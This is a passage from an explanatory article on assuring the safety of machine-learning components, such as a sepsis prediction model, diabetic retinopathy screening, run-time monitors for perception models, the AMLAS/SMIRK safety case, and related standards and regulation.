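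Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such an effect may have inflated their results. They found that the recorded frequency of sepsis did not change significantly after the new model went into use, which is reassuring, although the comparison could miss two effects that cancel out. The hospitals had also run an earlier version, so doctors were already used to acting on warnings.

### The Epic sepsis model

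Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released that earlier version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes.

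Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12 per cent involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. The researchers also examined how often the alerts would have given doctors new information. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

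Both the hospital and the definition of sepsis had changed in the test that produced the low score. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order helps to predict a later billing code without giving the doctor any warning. The study did not measure how much of the shortfall came from the billing-code label, the antibiotic orders or the different patients. The site clearly mattered in some way, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of the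 same model.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which addressed these criticisms of its method and which each health system can adjust using its own past records. The 2026 study followed this version through 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made the adjustment. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

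The sites still differed widely. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. The model did best at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two where more began later in the stay. When alerts were set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The study did not examine whether the warnings saved lives.

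According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness without early treatment. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google tested a system that looks for retinopathy in photographs of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system.

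The numbers come mainly from MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. In the laboratory, the system identified signs of the disease with over 90 per cent accuracy. It could give a result within ten minutes, while specialists elsewhere could take up to ten weeks. It was trained on high-quality scans, and Google had designed it to reject pictures below a certain quality. The nurses often took photographs in poor light and had dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a rejection rate of 8 to 39 per cent in the Thai programme.

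Staff told patients with rejected pictures to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. The system sent each picture to a remote computer, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

Here the inputs changed, and the quality check detected the change. The check may well have prevented wrong diagnoses, but Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked, so their results can't show how many.

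A separate study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the regional specialists who checked every picture as a safety measure. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph.

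Google has since licensed the model to three partners in India and Thailand, who aim to carry out 6 million screenings over ten years, subject to local approval. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Google Thailand, 2025) puts the Thai share at about 1 million. The system has been used more in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, checked after the system had screened 600,000 people. The system detected 97.0 per cent of the most serious cases and classed the remaining few as moderate, so it still referred them to a clinic. These figures cover only the 3,941 patients with usable photographs. Care for the other 13 per cent depended on what the clinic did next.

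### How run-time monitors work

The quality check in Thailand was a simple run-time monitor. There are several ways to build one.

*Checks on ODD parameters* compare measured conditions with the written limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe such checks for a car that parks itself. They trace the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to conditions such as fog, darkness and wet ground, and give each a measurable scale, such as visibility in metres. During operation, a probability model combines the measurements with what the developers know about the training data and the detector to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly.

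They also refine the limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. For one combination of lighting, fog and sun angle, one published rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, and another includes speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. A car driving at 60 km/h without rain in those conditions is therefore both outside and inside the ODD. An engineer can at least find this contradiction by reading the rules.

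*Out-of-distribution scores* measure how far an input lies from the training data. If the training pictures have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, a picture with a brightness of 50 is 3.5 standard deviations below the average, and the monitor can reject it. Other versions combine many measurements or calculate the distance to the nearest training examples. Another type uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the training pictures, and rejects any picture the network rebuilds badly.

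*Uncertainty estimates* come from the model's own behaviour. The confidence score that most classifiers attach to an answer takes the least computation, but networks can give high scores to wrong answers. Developers can also train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. This works poorly if the networks all make the same mistake because they learned it from the same data.

*Comparisons of recent inputs with training data* use many inputs together. Suppose 1 per cent of training pictures are darker than some level, and engineers take one picture at random from each of the last 1,000 trips. They would expect about 10 dark pictures, with a standard deviation of about 3. If they find 40, conditions have almost certainly changed, even though each picture resembles some picture in the training set. Because the comparison takes a thousand trips, it can help engineers decide when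 to investigate, but it can't help the car respond to the pedestrian in front of it.

None of these would detect the worn tyres unless the car measured grip. To detect a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), developers need either measurements of the missing variable or new records of the correct answer, which in medicine may take months to arrive.

### Four outcomes of a monitor

For any input, the model's output is acceptable or not, and the monitor accepts it or rejects it. In the braking system, this gives four outcomes:

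- *Correct acceptance*: the detector finds the pedestrian, and the monitor lets the controller use the result.
- *Correct rejection*: the detector overlooks the pedestrian, and the monitor reports that the result is unreliable.
- *Missed alarm*: the detector overlooks the pedestrian, and the monitor accepts the result.
- *False alarm*: the detector finds the pedestrian, but the monitor rejects the result.

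A stricter threshold usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. False alarms also outnumber correct ones when the model makes few errors. The detector in the earlier example made 400 errors per million encounters. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct results would catch 360 of these errors and miss 40. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 28 for every error it catches.

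### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, test several monitors on one task, finding the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They argue that the ODD, the training distribution and the model scope need different monitors, because an input can violate one while satisfying the others:

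- An aircraft may approach too steeply on a clear day. The picture looks ordinary, and only the position sensors show that the aircraft is outside the ODD.
- A faulty camera may add noise to the picture while the aircraft is exactly where it should be. A monitor that examines the picture can notice this.
- The model may fail on an ordinary picture from a permitted position. Neither of the other monitors has any reason to object, so a third has to look for signs of error inside the model or in its output.

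Many researchers apply the term "out-of-distribution" to detectors that read a network's internal values, but Dario and colleagues reserve it for monitors that examine only the input. If a monitor also reads internal values, nobody can tell whether an anomaly comes from an unusual picture or from the model misreading a normal one.

They draw the training distribution inside the ODD, since developers are supposed to collect data to match it. But 36 per cent of the 12,212 synthetic training pictures in their own dataset lay outside the ODD, and the researchers removed them. They then trained a small version of the YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways, and kept pictures of five other runways to guide development.

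The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and its roll, pitch and yaw against fixed ranges. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather information to check. The out-of-distribution monitor calculated four properties of each picture (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected pictures with an extreme value for any of them. The model-scope monitor used numbers from the detector's last internal layer. The researchers collected these numbers for correct detections in the training set, grouped similar ones and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejected any new detection whose numbers fell outside all the ranges.

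The main test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. A picture counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all pictures. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the pictures the monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Missed alarm | False alarm | Errors among accepted |
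|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 63.9 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 64.8 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 73.2 | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 48.7 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The last column is less encouraging, because the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of all pictures but the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Rejecting as many pictures at random would have caught errors in 8.2 per cent of all pictures, not far below the monitors' 9.7 per cent. Gains from separate random rejections would also add up, so the close match between the combined gain and the sum is weak evidence that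 each monitor recognises its own kind of failure.

The count somewhat overstates the ODD monitor's false alarms. If the aircraft is outside the ODD but the detector happens to find the runway, the rejection counts as a false alarm, even though nobody should be using the system there.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test pictures with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react. These are four of the 15 results, again in per cent of all pictures:

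| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Missed alarms, out-of-distribution | False alarms, out-of-distribution | Missed alarms, model scope | False alarms, model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

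The out-of-distribution monitor missed no errors on noisy pictures because it rejected nearly all of those pictures, including the many that the detector handled well. The researchers consider this acceptable for rare conditions. On pictures with medium-strength frost, the monitor missed most of the errors.

The model-scope monitor, the most selective of the three on ordinary pictures, did badly under strong noise, rejecting 6 per cent of the wrong results and 46 per cent of the right ones. This is probably because it examines detections, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds no runway. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unusual pictures before they reach this monitor, and state that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. The monitors were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated ones may work where these failed.

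### What happens after a rejection

A rejection only tells the system not to trust the model. It reduces harm if something safer can take over, which engineers call a fallback. Let *H* be the average harm from using a wrong output, *F* the average harm from using the fallback, and *r* the share of rejected outputs that really were wrong. Rejecting reduces expected harm if

*F* < *r* × *H*

With all three runway monitors, *r* is about 24 per cent, so the fallback must do less than about a quarter of the harm of a wrong detection. For the pedestrian monitor with 28 false alarms per caught error, *r* is about 3.5 per cent. Slowing down gently probably meets that condition, but braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind may not.

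The fallback must also work in the time available. The ODD for the runway detector extends to within 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) of touchdown. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers that distance in about two seconds. A pilot who is already watching the runway can continue by eye or climb away, but one who has been relying on the system, like the fallback operator in Tempe who was looking at her phone, may not react in time.

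In Thailand, patients the system rejected had to see a specialist, and the country had too few specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes, or 2.7 million people, each year. If the system had rejected one patient in five, each of the 200 specialists would have had 2,700 extra patients a year, on top of those in whom it had found disease. Patients who could not take another day off work might not have gone to the specialist, and so would not have been screened.

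Epic's second sepsis model also has a period without usable scores. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis during that time. The fallback is the care doctors would give without the model, which is adequate only if staff don't take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is well.

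The right fallback depends on the cause of the rejection. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor can help if the camera is faulty, but not if the scene contains a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned lorry. For an object of an unknown class, they advise against any response that depends on getting a better prediction. The car should instead slow down or stop without knowing what is ahead.

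### Detecting what the data omit

Developers usually fit monitors to the same records as the model. An out-of-distribution monitor can still detect a condition missing from those records, without needing examples of it, if the condition changes something that the monitor measures. The runway monitor, for example, learned only from clean pictures but rejected every picture with strong noise.

A wheelchair user crossing the road in daylight barely changes the brightness, saturation, entropy or edges of a picture, so a monitor based on those four properties would accept the picture even if the training set contained no wheelchair users. Monitors that use the detector's internal features represent objects better, but they depend on the features the detector has learned. If the detector treats the wheelchair user as background, it produces no detection for the monitor to check. If the detector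 relies on white stripes to find pedestrians, the monitor may not flag a road without stripes, because most recorded roads have stretches with neither stripes nor pedestrians.

The original data also cannot show how often the monitor fails on an omitted condition. Developers can get some indication by leaving out a condition that the data include. For example, they could remove all pictures of cyclists, refit the detector and monitor, and count how often the new monitor rejects the detector's errors on cyclists. If it misses most of them, they have little reason to trust it with wheelchair users. Catching them would be encouraging but indirect evidence, since a wheelchair user may look more like the remaining data than a cyclist does.

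A monitor that uses other information avoids part of the problem. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that measures the distance to any obstacle with a laser and compares it with the braking distance. This rule needs no pictures of people, so it cannot fail because some kind of person was missing from the training data. On a road, a laser reading alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object could hardly drive. Designers could limit the rule to solid objects that the car is about to hit. This would protect a wheelchair user whom both the detector and its monitor had overlooked, but the rule would still rest on assumptions that someone has to think of, such as that the laser works in heavy rain.

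The monitor's log does not record missed alarms, so developers have to look for them among the outputs it accepted. In the Indian retinopathy study, ophthalmologists did this by grading a random sample of patients, regardless of the system's output. But a random sample contains few cases of any rare condition, so failures on those cases can go undetected.

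## What standards and safety cases require

Before the braking system goes on sale, its developers have to convince a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor that the data fit the problem. They make that argument in the safety case. AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

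1. *Scope.* Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet, and in which environment.
2. *Model requirements.* They translate these into quantities they can measure on a model, such as the share of pedestrians it misses.
3. *Data.* They write data requirements, collect the records and check the records against the requirements.
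4. *Learning.* They train candidate models, keep a log of their decisions and choose one model with the help of internal test data.
5. *Verification.* People who did not develop the model test it on records that played no part in its development.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model, test it within the system and plan how to monitor it in service.

Each stage adds a piece to the argument, which engineers draw as a diagram with a claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Boxes at the side record context and assumptions. One of the first assumptions is that the engineers have identified the system's safety requirements correctly.

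*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case of this kind for a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK. A radar detects an object ahead, a YOLOv5 detector determines from the camera picture whether the object is a pedestrian, and a run-time monitor checks whether the picture resembles the training data. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They limited the ODD to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Even for an ODD this small, the safety case needed 34 documents, datasets and other items.

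### From a hazard to a number

The hazard analysis for SMIRK identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about ghost braking. The analysis led to the system requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

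In the second stage, Borg and colleagues split this sentence in two. For the "if", the component must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar shows an object less than four seconds from a collision. For the "only if", it must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. They then require the component to identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, miss at most 7 per cent within 50 metres, and produce false detections in at most 0.1 per cent of pictures within 80 metres.

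Ideally, engineers derive such limits from the hazard. Paterson and colleagues outline how this could work for a stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames each sign appears in, and how many detections the car needs before it responds. The example ends with a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames where one is within 80 metres, though the paper does not show the arithmetic.

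For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked by testing that it suited their system. The limits do not fit together well. Another requirement is that in 99 per cent of sequences of five pictures, the component may miss the pedestrian at most once. If a detector missed 7 per cent of pictures independently, it would miss two or more in

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4.2 per cent

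of sequences, four times the permitted share. A detector could therefore satisfy one requirement and clearly fail the other.

The second stage also narrowed the problem. Borg and colleagues took one requirement from an AMLAS example about pedestrian poses and limited it to upright poses. They state that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. Read literally, this excludes wheelchair users and people asleep on the road, although the hazard analysis gives no reason to treat them differently. An assessor can at least find the restriction and object to it, because it is in writing.

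### Data requirements that the data cannot fail

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and linked them to the model requirements in a table. To be complete, the data must show all types of pedestrian in the ODD, at every angle from which the camera can see an upright person, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. A script then generated 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated figures, or 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road.

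The developers decided which types of pedestrian the ODD contains by looking through the simulator's catalogue of objects, not by observing traffic or studying accidents. The catalogue offers men and women in casual and business clothes, boys, and male road workers, and they concluded that these are the pedestrians in the ODD. A dataset made from the same catalogue is bound to contain every type, so satisfying the completeness requirement provides no evidence about girls, female road workers or anyone else missing from the catalogue. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described the same reversal, in which the available data determine the ODD. This is defensible for a demonstrator that will only run in that simulator, but on a real road the developers would need a list of pedestrians from a source other than their data.

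Balance raised the question of what the dataset should resemble. The developers compared it with Swedish statistics:

| Group | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

The developers chose to match the distribution of fatal accidents, but included more women to reduce possible bias. Matching the distribution of all accidents would have required more than twice as many children. "Representative" therefore has no meaning in a safety case until developers name the distribution they want to match and justify that choice.

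The AMLAS diagram for this stage separates two claims. The first is that the data satisfy the data requirements, which developers can check by counting and measuring. The second is that the requirements are good enough that developers can train a safe model from data that satisfy them. The second claim connects the data space to the problem space, and its evidence is a written justification that may draw on expert review and statistical analysis.

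For SMIRK, the evidence was a formal inspection. Reviewers from the participating organisations read the documents separately for two weeks and then compared their findings. Such an inspection added two requirements to the system specification: the component must recognise pedestrians regardless of size, and regardless of appearance. The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. In the simplest version, if one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers find problems independently and that all problems are equally easy to find, and it does not count conditions that neither reviewer would ever think of.

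### What the tests of SMIRK show

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new pictures. The table shows the results for the detector alone and with the run-time monitor. Except in the last row, the percentages are shares of all pictures at those distances, including some without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
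| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The last limit is 1 per cent of sequences in the written requirement but 3 per cent in the table of results. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit, though Borg and colleagues report that it met all requirements.

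Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections, but also 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians. In the published breakdown by group, missed pictures of women rose from 74 to 87 and those of children from 4,126 to 4,329, mostly at distances outside the ODD. Missed pictures of men rose from 54 to 2,600. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The detector and monitor had learned from three adults in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated his appearance as an anomaly. The developers had also programmed it to keep rejecting any object it had rejected once.

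Nearly all the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. Because each figure acted out the same scenarios, the worker should appear at that distance in roughly 30,700 pictures, about as many as the child. On that estimate, SMIRK with its monitor missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of these pictures, above the limit of 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. SMIRK braked in all four system-test scenarios with the worker, but the misses still count against the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The worker is within the ODD and appears in the dataset, but not in the part used for training.

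For the deployment stage, the team selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake for any of the geometric shapes, but this is weak evidence about ghost braking on a road, where signposts or animals are more likely than such shapes to cause false alarms. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of these negative examples among their main lessons.

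The case is a demonstration, and these checks are possible because it is open. It also shows that developers can complete every AMLAS stage and still leave an assessor with substantial work. Paterson and colleagues cite other applications of AMLAS in sepsis treatment, prostate cancer diagnosis and wildfire alerts. These indicate that teams can use the method, but none compares the safety of systems built with and without it. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, and its developers intend it for use alongside standards for the whole system.

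### Laws, standards and guidance

AMLAS is voluntary, and so are many of the documents that regulators and manufacturers refer to. The main ones differ in legal force and in how far they have progressed:

| Document | Force | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Voluntary standard | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | December 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper | Guidance | Issue 02 in March 2024, proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 |
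| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed regulatory material | November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation | Voluntary standard | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law | 2024, with its application postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding recommendations | Draft in January 2025 |

*Road vehicles.* Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which the system's normal behaviour becomes dangerous, as it did in Tempe. They first verify that the system handles the hazardous scenarios they know about. Then they validate it by searching the problem space for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the system is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to harm. This estimate is hard to support because of the limits of failure-free testing. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components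 and defines a separate life cycle for datasets, with requirements, a safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

EASA's guidance for aviation contains numbered objectives for applicants, and slides from an EASA conference (2024) list those that concern data. Applicants must define the parameters of the learned component's ODD (DA-03) and write down the quality requirements for the data (DA-04). They must verify the data throughout (DM-07), then confirm that both the ODD and the datasets are appropriate (DM-08). DM-08 therefore allows that the ODD may be what needs correcting. But according to Werner and colleagues, EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

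EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities mentions only the first notice. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for, how they selected and labelled their data, and whether the data are representative. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on the proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

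ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American numbers of the document that Cofer outlined as AS6983, which measures completeness and representativeness against the ODD. A joint committee has worked on AI standards since 2019, and one of its chairs is Kaakai, whose categories of data separate outliers from novelties. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of 2026, with a companion document on use cases to follow in mid-2027. Until the standard is published, applicants have only a draft that may change.

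Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in relation to the system's intended purpose. Developers must consider the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, including the assumptions behind proxy labels. The developers of the care programme's algorithm, for example, would have had to write down that they assumed spending represented health needs. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and prescribes no method of measuring it.

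The Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. It amends the laws for those sectors so that the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes rules under them. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. For other high-risk systems, the duties were due to begin in August 2026 or August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

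*Medical devices in the United States.* The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its review on a device's intended use, which covers the patients, users and clinical setting and so serves much of the same purpose as an ODD. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent the intended patients, how they established the correct answers, and how performance differs between subgroups. Manufacturers may use another approach if it meets the legal requirements for selling the device.

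Under all these documents, the data is judged against a description that people have written, whether it is called an ODD, an intended purpose or an intended use. If the description leaves out wheelchair users, a dataset without them can pass. The main protections against this are ISO 21448's requirement to search for unknown scenarios and EASA's requirement to check the ODD itself.

### Where methods are missing

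Developers often know what they must show but have no accepted way to show it. According to the slides from EASA's conference, completeness and representativeness "often go unaddressed", and tools designed for this are scarce. The slides introduce MLEAP, a two-year research project with €1.475 million in EU funding, meant to find practical ways to meet EASA's objectives.

One of its examples is a program that transcribes what air traffic controllers say and must work with French and Chinese accents. Of the five collections of recordings on the slides, only Airbus's own, with 150 hours, includes Chinese accents. That gap is easy to find because the accents were named in advance. Deciding how many Chinese speakers, airports and kinds of background noise are enough is harder.

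The National Academies' study concludes that machine learning will need fundamentally different approaches to research and training before it can meet safety-critical standards. Several problems it describes affect particular stages of AMLAS. The second stage must refer to labelled examples, because nobody can specify what makes an image contain a car. The third stage can require data for only selected combinations of conditions. The results of the fifth stage may stop applying when the operating distribution changes.

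Paterson and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their own method. They list as open questions how to define precise measures for the model requirements, how to justify the four properties of the data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid in service. Their stop-sign example illustrates the second question. One data requirement calls for equal numbers of every road sign, but signs warning of particular animals were rare, so the developers merged them into one class, which satisfied the requirement. Whether this also made the dataset safer depends on whether a car should respond in the same way to a deer sign and a toad sign, which cannot be determined from the number of signs in each class.

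### Modelling causes and reassessing them

To address the remaining gap, Burton and colleagues (2026) propose that developers build causal models of the environment and reassess the safety argument repeatedly. A causal model represents which conditions influence which others, and through what steps. In a model for the braking system, a low sun and dark clothing might both reduce the contrast between a pedestrian and the background, causing the detector to miss people.

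Such a model can reduce the number of tests. Suppose the developers distinguish five positions of the sun and five shades of clothing. Without a causal model, they would have to measure the miss rate for all 25 combinations. If both conditions affect the detector *only* through contrast, they can measure the miss rate at, say, five levels of contrast and calculate the rest:

P(miss) = Σ P(miss | contrast) × P(contrast | sun, clothing) × P(sun, clothing)

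The sum runs over every combination of sun, clothing and contrast. If the developers move the system to a city further north, where the sun is often low, they need to replace only the last factor. They can also use the model to see which assumptions to monitor. If cars in service record many misses at high contrast, something other than low contrast must be causing them.

This approach assumes that developers can identify the important causes and discover their mistakes later. The assumption about contrast fails if, for example, a low sun also shines into the lens and produces bright spots that hide pedestrians whatever they are wearing. A causal model that omits wheelchairs has the same gap as an ODD that omits them, and developers may be less likely to suspect the gap because the model is neatly structured.

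Reassessment can correct such omissions once someone has noticed them. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Use of the system revealed that it could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the accompanying map. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and its discovery led to a reassessment of the original hazard analysis.

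Rare conditions take longer to discover. If 10,000 cars each drive for one hour a day, a condition that occurs once in ten million hours will appear about once every 1,000 days. The developers then have to recognise it, which is difficult because the detector doesn't log pedestrians it misses. If the first clear sign is a collision, reassessment can only help prevent later ones.

### Minimising trust in the learned component

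Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would minimise the need to trust the learned component rather than try to establish that it is trustworthy. They propose defence in depth, in which simpler systems guard the learned component and intervene if it would cause harm. Some of these guards can be conventional software that engineers can specify and verify in full.

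Specifying a guard takes less knowledge of the problem space than specifying the component it protects. The factory robot's laser rule, for example, works without a list of everything that might be in the robot's way. EASA's September 2026 paper applies a related principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check.

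The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and an independent guard also fails once in 1,000, they fail together once in a million encounters. But if both miss the same one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because the guard also uses a camera and was trained on similar images, the joint failure rate is about 100 times as high. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty. On a road, a guard often needs machine learning itself to perceive other vehicles and people, so they also recommend diverse components and small operating domains ("micro-ODDs") to limit how much depends on each one.

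A guard must also protect against the right hazard. SMIRK brakes only when the radar, the detector, the run-time monitor and a set of simple rules all agree. This protects against ghost braking, but each of these checks is another opportunity to miss a pedestrian, as the results for the construction worker suggest. The driver is the only remaining guard against a missed pedestrian. Another guard against this hazard would have to be able to brake when the detector had found nothing, which would cause some ghost braking. To choose between these designs, engineers need to know how often each error would occur and how much harm it would do, which again requires knowledge of the operating distribution.

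The approach also works only while the guard remains in place, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency brake in the Tempe car.

Medicine often has no equivalent of braking distance on which to base a simple guard. A hospital could protect its pneumonia patients with a rule that nobody with asthma goes home on the model's advice alone. That rule would have covered the one error the researchers knew about in the 1990s, but not a similar error for patients with a history of chest pain.
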